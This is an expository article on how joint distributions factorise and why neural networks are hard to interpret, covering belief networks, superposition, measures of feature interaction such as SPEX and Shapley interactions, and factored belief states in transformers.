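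| Check brackets nested at most two deep | Recurrent network, two-layer transformer | One-layer transformer |
| Check whether two halves of a text are identical | Two-layer transformer | Recurrent network, one-layer transformer |
| Copy the label of the most similar earlier example | Two-layer transformer | Recurrent network |

"Small" means that the size either stays constant or grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

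In the first task, the position comes after the text. Suppose one person runs the recurrent network on the text and passes only the hidden vector to a second person, who then chooses a position. The second person can recover any token, so the vector must contain all of them. For binary tokens, the vector therefore needs at least N bits. A transformer still has a vector for every token, and the query only has to pick out the right one.

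The bracket task is easy for a recurrent network because it only has to remember which brackets are still open, and there are never more than two. A single small attention layer cannot do it. Suppose one person holds the odd positions of the text and another holds the even positions. They can compute the layer's output by exchanging a few softmax sums, but they have to exchange almost N bits to check the brackets.

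In experiments with texts of up to 400 tokens, a one-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers learned to output the right token almost perfectly. Larger recurrent networks, with up to six layers and 256 hidden numbers, got worse beyond 100 tokens. On a bracket task, one-layer transformers struggled beyond length 100, while small recurrent networks and two-layer transformers remained almost perfect. These results agree with the theory but do not test it directly, because the proof rules out success only on much longer texts. For a recurrent network with 128 numbers of 64 bits, that means texts longer than 8,192 tokens, so the failures on short texts must come from training.

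The transformer's advantage also disappears if its context is too short. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) studies how transformers recall items from earlier in a text when each layer has a limited window. They succeed only if the layers' windows add up to a length proportional to that of the whole text.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a larger gap for accepting or rejecting strings. Some transformers are exponentially smaller than any recurrent network that gives the same answers. The proof constructs small transformers that check whether a string correctly records a very long count. Each step requires a comparison with an entry far back in the string, which attention can find directly. The shortest string that such a transformer accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, while the transformer's size grows only as a power of *n*. The proof covers a simplified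 attention that selects a single position and leaves the softmax case open.

Recurrent networks have an advantage on tasks that require many sequential updates. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that transformers are less expressive than general recurrent networks at tracking a changing state without limit. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* proves, under a standard but unproven assumption of complexity theory, that models with a fixed number of computational steps cannot even approximate many hidden Markov models. A distribution can therefore have small pairwise factors, with the help of a latent variable, and still be impossible for a network of fixed depth to approximate.

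If a small transformer and an exponentially larger recurrent network give the same answer to every input, they define the same joint distribution, so a measure based on that distribution gives them the same score. The score can also be high for a simple task. For example, a model that reports the token at a given position needs a factor that contains every token in the text. But once the position is known, only one token matters, just as rain mattered to the robot only when it went outside.

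## Why are hidden units harder to separate than the variables of a Bayesian network?

Adding a latent variable can split a distribution that does not otherwise factorise. In the hidden Markov model above, the topic of the text did this for the words "loan" and "water". A deep network also has many latent variables, called *hidden units*, each a number that the network computes between input and output. Including them makes the joint distribution factorise, but the factors are very large, and the units often don't stand for anything a person could name.

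### A neural network as a Bayesian network

The *sigmoid belief network*, which Neal described in 1992, is a Bayesian network built like a neural network. Every variable is binary, and each one is a logistic regression on its parents. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, write this as:

P(Sᵢ = 1 | parents of Sᵢ) = σ(hᵢ + Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

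The number hᵢ is the intercept and the Jᵢⱼ are the weights. As in any Bayesian network, the joint distribution is the product of these terms.

In the usual arrangement, the units form layers, with the data at the bottom and the arrows pointing down. Each layer then depends directly only on the one above it. Xie and Marsili (2021), in *A random energy approach to deep learning*, use this Markov property to factorise a later variant, the *deep belief network*. With the data in layer s₀ and three hidden layers above it, the formula is:

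P(s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃) = P(s₀ | s₁) · P(s₁ | s₂) · P(s₂ | s₃) · P(s₃)

Xie and Marsili trained such a network on images of handwritten digits. It had 784 pixels at the bottom and ten hidden layers, which shrank from 500 units to 5. If the pixels are black or white, a network of this shape has about 560,000 weights and intercepts. A full table for the pixels alone would have about 10²³⁶ rows.

Each unit of an ordinary feedforward network is a fixed function of the input, not a random variable. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) treats such a network as an approximation to a sigmoid belief network, whose units are randomly 0 or 1. The ordinary network passes on each unit's probability instead of a random value. This approximation can be poor. In the paper's example, a unit detects a car from two parts, a wheel that is present with probability 50% and a roof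 that is present with probability 30%. Suppose both weights are 10 and the intercept is −15, so that the unit is almost certain to be on if both parts are present and almost certain to be off otherwise. If the parts are independent, the correct probability that the unit is on is 15%. An ordinary network uses the two probabilities as inputs and computes σ(5 + 3 − 15), which is 0.1%.

Conditional independence is also uninformative when units are fixed functions of the input. Once we know the input to a feedforward network, we know the value of every unit, so no unit gives any further information about another. This is true of any function, however complicated, so it doesn't help a reader understand the network.

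### Every unit has a whole layer as its parents

A unit's *fan-in* is the number of parents it has. The largest fan-in in the student network is two, and the Pathfinder graph averages fewer than two arrows per variable. But in most neural networks, a unit's parents are the entire neighbouring layer.

Suppose each unit has 4,096 binary parents. A table for one unit would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ rows, or about 10¹²³³. The logistic form reduces this to 4,097 numbers, but the factor still contains 4,097 variables. Ordinary training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, and a reader can't ignore small weights. If 4,000 of the parents have a weight of 0.01 each, together they can change the log-odds by 40, far more than a single parent with a weight of 5.

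A high fan-in also makes Markov blankets too large to be useful. In a stack of such layers, the blanket of one unit contains the 4,096 units above it, the 4,096 below it and the other 4,095 in its own layer, which share its children. The total is 12,287 units, compared with three variables in the blanket of intelligence in the student network.

Exact calculation also becomes impossible. In the moral graph, a unit and its 4,096 parents form a clique, so the treewidth is at least 4,096.

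### Observing the data makes the hidden units dependent

Generating an image from a sigmoid belief network is easy. We sample values for the top layer and then for each layer below it in turn. Inferring the hidden units from an image is much harder, because each pixel is a collider, and observing it makes its parents dependent on each other through explaining away.

The logarithm of a single factor shows where the dependence comes from:

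log P(Sᵢ | parents of Sᵢ) = hᵢSᵢ + Σⱼ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ − log(1 + exp(hᵢ + Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ))

In a logistic regression the features are known, so the last term is a constant for each case. Here the features are hidden units whose values are unknown, and the last term can involve all of them at once. As Saul and colleagues point out, an undirected model of the same distribution therefore generally needs high-order interactions, even though every arrow in the directed network joins only two units.

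Suppose two hidden units are each on with probability 10%, independently, and both are parents of one pixel, with weights of 6 and an intercept of −4. If the pixel is on, the probability that the first unit is on rises to 49%. If we then learn that the second unit is on, that probability falls to 11%, and if we learn that it is off, the probability rises to 84%. A real image has hundreds of pixels that share parents in this way. A first hidden layer of 500 units alone has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations.

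One solution is to treat the hidden units as independent given the data. The *mean field* method of Saul and colleagues gives each hidden unit its own probability and adjusts these probabilities for each image, so that their product is as close as possible to the true distribution. In the example with one pixel, the best product gives both hidden units a probability of about 48%, which is nearly right for each unit on its own. But because the product ignores that the two units are alternative explanations, it implies a 23% chance that both are on and a 27% chance that neither is, when the true figures are 5% and 8%.

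Another solution is to change the model. A *restricted Boltzmann machine* has one visible and one hidden layer, with a pairwise factor for each connection between them and no arrows. According to *Deep Temporal Sigmoid Belief Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2015), its hidden units are independent of each other given the visible ones, so they are fast to infer. But the model has a normalising constant that is hard to compute, and summing over the hidden units gives a distribution over the pixels that can contain interactions of any order.

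In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh combined the two designs. They chose the distribution of the hidden units so that its dependencies cancel those that explaining away creates. This let them train a deep belief network one layer at a time, with an undirected model for the top two layers. Designers can therefore sometimes avoid explaining away, at least during training.

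When a feedforward network is used in the ordinary way, the input is known and determines the hidden units, so none of them is uncertain. But if we know only the output, for example that the network classified a picture as a car, many combinations of hidden units could have produced it, and learning the value of one changes what we should expect of the others.

### Each layer multiplies the order of the interactions

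As in a transformer, extra layers can raise the order of the interactions. We use squaring as an example because it gives a polynomial, whose terms we can count. Suppose one unit computes u = (x₁ + x₂)² and another computes v = (x₃ + x₄)². Each contains an interaction between two inputs. A third unit computes (u + v)², which includes the term 8x₁x₂x₃x₄, an interaction among all four. Each unit has only two parents, but expanding the third unit's formula in the original inputs gives 19 terms.

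Suppose a network has 100 inputs and layers of 100 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the whole previous layer, adds an intercept and squares the result.

| Layers | Weights and intercepts | Highest degree | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 2 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 20,200 | 4 | 4,598,126 |
| 3 | 30,300 | 8 | about 3.5 × 10¹¹ |

Each extra layer adds the same number of parameters but doubles the degree of the polynomial. With three layers, about half of the possible terms are products of eight different inputs.

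The last column exaggerates the network's complexity, because 30,300 parameters can't set 350 billion coefficients independently. As with parity, the expanded formula is a poor way to describe the function. But the compact description consists of the hidden units, so a reader who wants to avoid the 350 billion terms has to understand what the units mean.

### Three features in two units

A network can use a distributed code, in which several hidden units together represent each concept. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) suggests that the term "distributed" covers two ideas, composition and superposition. In composition, units that each have a meaning combine to describe many things. For example, a unit for colour and a unit for shape can together represent a red square. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units.

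The simplest case has three features and two units. We give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others, and add the directions of the features that are present. To check for a feature, we project the sum onto that feature's direction and replace negative values with zero.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
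| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The code works perfectly if at most one feature is present. With two, the right features show up, but at half strength. With all three, the features cancel out, and the readings are the same as if none were present. Such a code is useful when features are rare. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of cases, compared with 50% if each is present half the time.

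The three features are easy to describe because their joint distribution is a product of one-variable factors, but no feature has its own unit. Unit 1 responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 can't distinguish B from C. The two units are uncorrelated if the features are equally common, but unit 2 must be 0 when unit 1 is 1, so the units are not independent and their joint distribution is not a product of one-variable factors.

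A unit can also respond to several concepts without superposition. Two features might lie along the diagonals of the plane whose axes are two units' activations, so that both units respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features exactly. No rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

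Small networks learn superposition in experiments, which suggests large ones may as well. Anthropic considers splitting such codes into independent components necessary for understanding neural networks. Researchers attempt this with tools such as *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero.

### Training does not assign meanings

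The designers of Pathfinder named each variable before they filled in its table. Training a neural network adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, but nothing ties a hidden unit to a concept. A unit's position in its layer is also arbitrary. Ten units in a layer can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders without changing the network's output, as long as their weights move with them.

People can try to add the labels later. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) warns that unchecked labels for internal components may not reflect what the components do. In the example above, a researcher who looked only at the cases with the highest values of unit 2 would find feature B and might name the unit after it, missing that negative values indicate C.

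It is less clear that missing labels are the main reason deep networks are hard to understand. In the philosophy of science, one proposed test is to take a transparent model, such as a small decision tree or naive Bayes classifier, add a single property of deep networks, and see whether people can still explain its predictions. By this test, several properties that people blame for opacity are not sufficient:

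- *Nonlinearity*: a tax that applies only above a threshold is nonlinear, but taxpayers can follow it.
- *Continuous values*: naive Bayes already uses them.
- *Latent variables without a given meaning*: a small topic model has them and remains readable. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no stranger than mass, which combines volume and density.

Size alone, however, is enough to make a model's predictions opaque. In naive Bayes, a reader can consider each word of a film review separately, and can follow an explanation in which four positive words outweigh two negative ones. Nobody can keep track of thousands of words on each side, even though the distribution factorises just as well. This is the conclusion of the philosophical argument, which also includes the conjecture that no small model is opaque in this way. Training on random batches of data causes a separate problem, because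 even a network with two parameters may give no clue to how the data produced them.

This challenges the measure based on joint distributions, since it implies that factorisation can't make a large model easy to understand. But it doesn't show that factorisation is irrelevant, because the test adds one property at a time to a small model and never compares two models of the same size, one with separate effects and one with many interactions. Mass is also an easy example, because physicists have a name for it and know the formula. The conclusion about latent variables depends on the inputs and outputs keeping their labels, so that a reader can work out what a small hidden unit represents from its inputs. In the student network with its variables renamed X₁ to X₅, a reader would have no labels to start from.

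In the current (2025) version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) accepts that a deep network as a whole can represent its subject, but sees no good reason to believe that its parts generally represent parts of that subject. He considers the representation largely global, without stable local parts. The student network does have such parts. Its table P(L | G) describes the professor's habits, and if she becomes stricter, only that table has to change. If a deep network predicted the letters, the effect of her habits might be spread over all its weights.

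Duede's claim is about a lack of evidence, so better evidence could overturn it. The code with three features shows that local meaning could exist without being visible in single units, since each direction in the plane stands for one feature but neither unit does. Finding such directions in large networks would count against the claim if their meaning stayed the same from one input to another.

A hidden unit's meaning can also depend on how people build the network. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) distinguishes between applying a generic network to any data and letting a scientific theory constrain the network's design. A designer who reserves a unit for a known quantity gives it an interpretation in advance, much as the designers of a Bayesian network do for its variables.

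### Could small pieces exist anyway?

Poggio (2026) argues in *A Perspective* that any function can be broken into small pieces if a computer can evaluate it efficiently, meaning in a time that grows only as a power of the input's length. He calls such a function *compositionally sparse* because it is a composition of simpler functions that each have only a few inputs, however many inputs the whole function has. At each step, a computer changes a few bits based on a few others, so we can write the whole calculation as a circuit of small parts. A deep network with few connections can imitate this circuit. The argument also covers AI models, since they run on computers.

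Parity, for example, doesn't factorise on its own, but it does if we add latent variables that record whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Each latent variable depends only on the latent variable before it and one of the original variables, so no factor has more than three variables.

A function made of small pieces is also easier to learn. Standard methods need on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters to approximate a general smooth function of 1,000 variables with an error of 0.1. If the function is a composition of pieces with two inputs each, the number is proportional to 10². According to Poggio, this explains why deep networks can learn from data with so many dimensions.

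We can split a hidden unit into pieces with fewer inputs, but the pieces may not mean anything. A unit with 4,096 parents adds up 4,096 weighted inputs, which we can rewrite as 4,095 additions of two numbers each. The fan-in falls from 4,096 to two, but the reader now has thousands of running totals to interpret, and the total after the first 2,000 inputs probably doesn't correspond to any concept. The same rewriting works for any efficiently computable model, so we can't use it to tell models that people understand from models that they don't.

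It also doesn't show that a trained network uses small pieces. Poggio accepts that the structure may not be explicit in a trained network, and that training often requires dense networks with far more parameters than the final function needs. He also describes attention as using a limited set of positions, although the softmax denominator includes every available position.

Poggio predicts that researchers can delete most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers, until each unit has only a few connections, with little loss of accuracy. He cites evidence that some language models keep most of their performance with up to 99% of their weights removed. But the theorem doesn't imply this prediction, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. A sparse version can exist even if the weights found by training aren't close to it.

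A unit with 4,096 parents would still have about 41 after 99% of them were removed. If those 41 are binary, they have around two trillion combinations of values.

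## How many inputs interact in a trained network?

A deep network can produce interactions among any number of inputs, but training may leave most of them close to zero. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, because an interaction is a property of the function that turns inputs into predictions.

### Splitting a function by order

*Functional decomposition* writes a prediction function of *p* features as a sum of parts that involve more and more of them:

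f(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

The formula has a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair of features, and so on up to one effect for all the features together. Like the chain rule, it applies to every function, so it doesn't simplify anything by itself. With p features, it has 2ᵖ terms, and the function is simple only if most of them are zero.

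Suppose a model predicts how many days late a parcel will arrive. It adds one day if the parcel is oversized (x₁ = 1) and four days if the parcel both goes abroad (x₂ = 1) and leaves in December (x₃ = 1), so f = x₁ + 4x₂x₃. If the three features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the parts are:

| Part | Value in days | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.5 | |
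| Oversized | +0.5 if yes, −0.5 if no | 8% |
| Abroad | +1 if yes, −1 if no | 31% |
| December | +1 if yes, −1 if no | 31% |
| Abroad and December | +1 if both or neither, −1 if only one | 31% |

For an oversized parcel that goes abroad in June, the sum is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 day, which is correct. Going abroad adds two days on average across parcels sent in December and at other times, so it has an effect of its own even though the formula has no separate term for it.

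The split becomes ambiguous when features are correlated. Suppose half of all parcels still go abroad and half leave in December, but most foreign parcels are Christmas presents, so the two features agree for 90% of parcels. With the same one-feature effects, the interaction's share of the variance falls from 31% to 9%. If the features always agree, the share is zero, and the formulas 4x₂x₃, 4x₂ and 2x₂ + 2x₃ give the same prediction for every parcel that exists. The amount of interaction therefore depends on P(X) as well as on the model, as the meaning of a regression weight does.

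To get a unique answer, researchers have to add a constraint. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) uses one that ties each one-feature effect to the feature's *partial dependence plot*. This plot shows the average prediction after setting the feature to a given value in every row of the data. When features are correlated, the average includes cases that rarely occur, such as parcels sent abroad in June. *Accumulated local effects* avoid most of this problem. For a numerical feature such as a parcel's weight, they measure how the prediction changes with small changes in weight, then add up the changes in prediction along the scale.

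### Three numbers for any model

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, turned accumulated local effects into a general measure of complexity. It consists of three numbers, which anyone who can run the model can estimate:

- *Number of features used*: how many features change the prediction when their values change.
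- *Interaction strength*: the share of the variance of the predictions that the constant and the one-feature effects leave unexplained. For the parcel model with independent features, it is 0.31.
- *Main effect complexity*: how many coefficients it takes, on average, to approximate the curve of a one-feature effect with straight segments. A straight line scores 1.

The number of features and the interaction strength resemble the two parts of the measure based on joint distributions, but they describe the prediction function, not the data distribution.

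Molnar and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on four prediction tasks. Three kinds had no interactions between inputs. The table compares the most accurate of these three with the most accurate model overall, which was always a *random forest* (an average of many decision trees) or a *support vector machine* (which compares each case with training examples).

| Task | Features | Squared error without interactions | Lowest squared error | Interaction strength of the best model |
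|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 9 | 539,538 | 424,184 | 0.04 |
| House prices | 13 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 0.10 |
| Superconductors | 81 | 337.4 | 167.4 | 0.25 |
| Age of abalone | 8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.12 or 0.30 |

The interactions never accounted for more than 30% of the variance. Molnar and colleagues concluded that one-feature effects describe bicycle rentals adequately. That seems too generous, because the best model had 21% lower error than the best model without interactions, though some of the gain may come from better one-feature curves. Two models predicted the age of abalone equally well, but one had less than half the interaction strength of the other and only straight-line effects. The amount of interaction in a trained model can therefore come from the method rather than the task.

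In another experiment, they searched for models that predict the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10. The search produced 27 models with different trade-offs between accuracy and the three measures. The most accurate had an average error of 0.41 points and an interaction strength of 0.64. A linear model with no interactions had an error of 0.58.

None of these models is a neural network, and interaction strength does not measure how many interactions a model has. On the superconductor task, a decision tree with two levels and three features scored 0.22, almost as high as the random forest with 81 features. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also combines interactions of all orders. The exclusive-or of two coins and the parity of 20 coins therefore both score 1.

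### What a count of pairs misses

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, made similar measures part of the training process. Their algorithm searches for models with low error, few features, few interacting pairs, and few features whose effect changes direction. It selects which features the model may use and which of these may interact. In their benchmarks, the resulting models matched or beat standard boosted trees and explainable boosting machines.

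Both x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ contain three interacting pairs, so counting pairs can't distinguish them. Schneider and colleagues therefore sort features into groups and treat all the features in a group as interacting. If A interacts with B and B with C, the pair A and C is also counted. This rule penalises high-order interactions, but it also penalises simple structures. Ten features in a chain, each interacting only with its neighbours, have nine interacting pairs, but the rule counts 45, the same as for one interaction among all ten. Yet a chain is one of the easiest structures to factorise in a joint distribution.

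How much a pairwise model loses depends on the interaction. Suppose a prediction is 1 if certain features are all present and 0 otherwise, and each feature is present half of the time, independently of the others. The best approximation of each order then explains this much of the variance:

| Features that must all be present | One-feature effects | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four features |
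|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | | |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 100% | |
| 4 | 27% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| 8 | 3% | 14% | 36% | 64% |

Parity is worse, because no approximation below the full order explains any of it.

Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions*, estimated how much a model limited to pairwise interactions misses on real data. They fitted an additive model with curves for single features and terms for pairs, then trained an extra function of all the features on the remaining error. The extra function reduced the test error by 2% for California house prices and by 0.4% for a survey of café customers. Forcing some curves to only rise or only fall, such as making predicted prices rise with local income, helped more in both cases. The gain from higher orders was small partly because the extra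 function could only explain what the curves and pairs had left over. But the complete model also had a lower test error than ordinary boosted trees, which can use high-order interactions from the start.

Models may also stop at pairs because higher orders require too much computation. Online advertisers, for example, have a fraction of a second to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement, using attributes with huge numbers of possible values, such as the user's identity. A million values make 500 billion possible pairs. A *factorization machine* gives each value a short vector and calculates the weight of a pair as the dot product of its two vectors. With vectors of ten numbers, it needs only 10 million parameters for all the pairs. Its name refers to factorising the table of weights, not a distribution. Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to higher orders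 in *tensorFM*, where the time for one prediction grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

### Explaining one prediction with Shapley interactions

A decomposition can also explain a single prediction. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a prediction among its features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. For example, suppose a model predicts a five-day delay for an oversized parcel sent abroad in December, and 0 represents a missing feature. Being oversized always adds one day. Going abroad adds four days if December was added before it, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 2, as is December's.

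These three numbers add up to the correct five days, but using them to predict the delay for a normal-sized parcel sent abroad in June would wrongly give two days. *Shapley interactions* also give values to groups of features. With pairs included, the oversized package adds one day and the combination of abroad and December adds four, which gives the correct delay for every subset of the features.

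Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) used *shapiq*, a software package for such calculations, to test how well explanations of each order reproduce a model's output on all subsets of the features. For problems with up to 16 features, they could run the model on every subset, of which there are 65,536 for 16 features. Explanations that included pairs were much more accurate than those limited to single features. Adding higher orders generally improved the explanations further, and the highest order is exact by definition. When a single large interaction dominated, low-order explanations were less accurate the more features it involved, which matches the table above.

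The improvement at each step also depends on how the method distributes the interactions it omits. One version of Shapley interactions fits its values to the subsets as closely as possible, so its accuracy rises with every order. Two others follow different rules and can become less accurate at some steps.

More accurate explanations are also longer, because the number of groups grows as quickly as the number of interaction terms in a regression. Muschalik and colleagues warn that so much information may lead people to misread the explanation.

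### Digits with and without higher-order statistics

A network can only learn to use high-order patterns if the data contain them. Fischer, René and colleagues (*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, 2022) removed these patterns from the data and measured how much accuracy the networks lost. For each digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, they calculated the mean of every pixel and the covariance of every pair of pixels, then drew artificial images from a normal distribution with those means and covariances. A normal distribution has only pairwise dependencies. People can still recognise the digits in these images.

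Small networks trained on the original images classified about 94% of real test images correctly. Networks trained on the artificial images scored about 2.4 percentage points lower on the same test. So, for this task, the averages and the 306,936 pairs of pixels contain most of the information the networks used.

The data here have only pairwise structure, which favours pairwise models. If each class has a normal distribution, the log-odds between two classes contain no interactions among more than two inputs. A trained network might still use higher-order interactions to approximate this function, so the experiment shows what the task requires but not exactly what the network computes.

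According to Fischer and colleagues, most of the higher-order information enters in the first layer. Each unit in a wide layer adds up many weakly dependent inputs, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The researchers built a simplified model of the network that tracks only averages and covariances from layer to layer. When they trained it on the same pairwise statistics, it was only 0.9 points less accurate than the networks that learned from the artificial images.

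The result doesn't apply to every task. Fischer and colleagues constructed two classes with identical averages and covariances, so only statistics of three or more variables could separate them. Ordinary networks classified at least 96% of cases correctly, while the model based on averages and covariances was no better than chance. Adding third-order statistics to that model removed most of the difference in accuracy.

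On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the model limited to pairs scored 37.6% and the ordinary networks 34.8%. Networks with a design better suited to images are far more accurate, which suggests that the photographs do contain useful higher-order patterns. Fischer and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks fail to extract these patterns when the input has thousands of dimensions. A network may therefore have few high-order interactions because it has learned the task poorly.

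### Interactions between words in language models

Text is harder to study because a prediction can depend on hundreds of words. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive only because "never" and "fails" appear together, but explanations based on single words give each of them a positive score. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for calculating interactions could handle only about 20 inputs.

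Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended this to about 1,000. Their method hides some of the inputs behind a mask, runs the model and records how its output changes. They tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a film review is positive | DistilBERT | Words |
| Answer questions that combine several Wikipedia articles | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Sentences |
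| Count, add or sort facts from a paragraph | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Words |

SPEX writes the output as a sum of parities. For each set S of inputs, it adds or subtracts a number F(S), depending on whether an even or odd number of the inputs in S are visible:

f(mask) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of visible inputs in S)

A thousand inputs have about 8.3 trillion possible sets of up to five, too many to check one by one. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them have an F(S) close to zero, and searches in three steps:

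1. It chooses the masks so that the sets fall into groups, and calculates the total of each group. With the settings in the experiments, there are three ways of grouping, each with 256 groups.
2. If only one set in a group has a large F(S), further masks change the sign of the total in a pattern that identifies the set. SPEX decodes this pattern in the same way as a radio receiver corrects errors in a signal.
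3. It subtracts the sets it has found from the other groups, which may leave another group with only one large set, and repeats the search.

For 1,000 inputs, explaining a single output this way takes about 38,000 runs of the model. The method can find at most 768 sets, one per group.

Kang and colleagues checked each explanation on 10,000 new random masks. For long texts, SPEX reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than explanations based on single inputs. On the Wikipedia questions, the sentences it selected also agreed with those people had marked as necessary for the answer. Most interactions involved fewer than five inputs.

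Other work supports the assumption of few interactions. Kang and colleagues write that sparse interactions are widely observed in practice, and cite theoretical studies of them by Ren and colleagues. *ProxySPEX*, a follow-up that aims to explain a model's outputs with fewer runs, cites evidence that transformers can be written with few parity terms.

Attention layers can create interactions of every order even when the measured orders are low. In the film example above, the three-way interaction among the positive words was almost as large as the pairwise ones. But if we mask each of these words half the time, single words explain 62% of the variance in the log-odds, pairs 31% and the triple only 7%. The three-way interaction therefore adds little to predictions that already include single words and pairs.

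SPEX's method also favours low orders. Its settings assume that interactions rarely involve more than five inputs, so it could miss larger ones. Random masking also makes larger interactions harder to detect. If an effect requires ten particular words, all ten are visible in only one mask out of 1,024, so leaving the effect out hardly changes the score, even though it may be important for the original text.

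The number of interactions also depends on the kind of term used to count them. The parity of 20 inputs is a single term in SPEX, but it takes over a million terms if each one stands for a set of inputs that are all present. Conversely, a rule that requires 20 words to be present is one term of that second kind, but it takes over a million parities. So even a simple function that needs few terms of one kind may need many of another.

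Even with these reservations, the measured interactions are far fewer than the architecture allows. A list of at most 768 terms, out of trillions of possible ones, reproduces the output better than single words do. But each list applies only to masked versions of one review, and doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced a word with another. Explaining another review takes another 38,000 runs and can produce a different list.

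## Do transformers learn separable parts during training?

Measuring how inputs interact shows what a network's output depends on, but not whether the network has separate parts inside. Researchers often look for such parts by training small transformers on artificial data. Because they write the program that generates the data, they know the data's parts and can check whether the network's internal vectors contain them.

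### Belief states

Many of these experiments use processes with hidden states, like the text above whose topic was either money or rivers. The next word depends on the topic, but a model receives only the words, so the best it can do is calculate the probability of each topic given the text so far. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

After each word in that example, Bayes' rule updates the probability of the current topic. Combining that updated probability with the 10% chance that the topic changes gives the probability of the next word's topic.

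| Text so far | Current topic is money | Next topic is money | Next word is "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loan" | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| "loan loan" | 92% | 84% | 70% |
| "water loan" | 58% | 57% | 54% |

If two texts lead to the same belief state, the best predictions for everything that follows are the same, so a model can discard the text once it has the belief state. With two topics, one number describes the belief state because the probabilities sum to one. With three hidden states, the belief state needs two numbers and is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

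Earlier experiments found this geometry inside transformers, where texts with similar belief states produce similar vectors. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied processes with several hidden parts.

### Joint and factored representations

Suppose the text also has a tone, formal or informal. Topic and tone have four combinations, so a *joint representation*, which covers every combination, needs three free numbers. But if topic and tone are independent given the text so far, two numbers are enough. For example, if the probability that the topic is money is 0.9 and the probability that the tone is formal is 0.6, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A *factored representation* stores only the separate probabilities. It keeps each latent factor in its own *subspace*, a set of directions at right angles to those of the other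 factors.

With N latent factors of d hidden states each, a joint representation needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions and a factored one needs N(d − 1). For three states, this gives:

| Latent factors | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

The factored representation loses no information if the latent factors are conditionally independent given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues prove that the factors stay conditionally independent throughout a sequence if they start out independent and each token updates them separately. But if a token makes them dependent, for example through explaining away, their separate probabilities no longer determine the probability of a combination, and predictions get worse.

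### Five latent factors in one token

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues combined five small processes. Three were hidden Markov models with three states each. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate the other two, but two numbers are also enough to track each of them, so the comparison is still between 242 dimensions and 10.

At every step, each of the five processes produces a symbol. The three hidden Markov models have three possible symbols each, and the other two processes have four each. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations has its own token. The transformer receives only the token's number, such as 347, which does not show that the token stands for five symbols.

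The researchers examined the *residual stream*, the vector that a transformer keeps for each position and that every layer reads from and adds to. They used several measurements:

- *Regression*: they fitted a linear formula that predicts the correct belief state of each latent factor from the residual stream. It worked well for all five. This shows that the information is present, but not that it has the factored form, because the same formula would work on a joint representation.
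- *Number of dimensions*: they counted how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of the variance of the vectors. For a factored representation the answer is 10. For a joint one it is 135, because many of the 242 dimensions vary little. The transformer began at about 100 and settled at 11.
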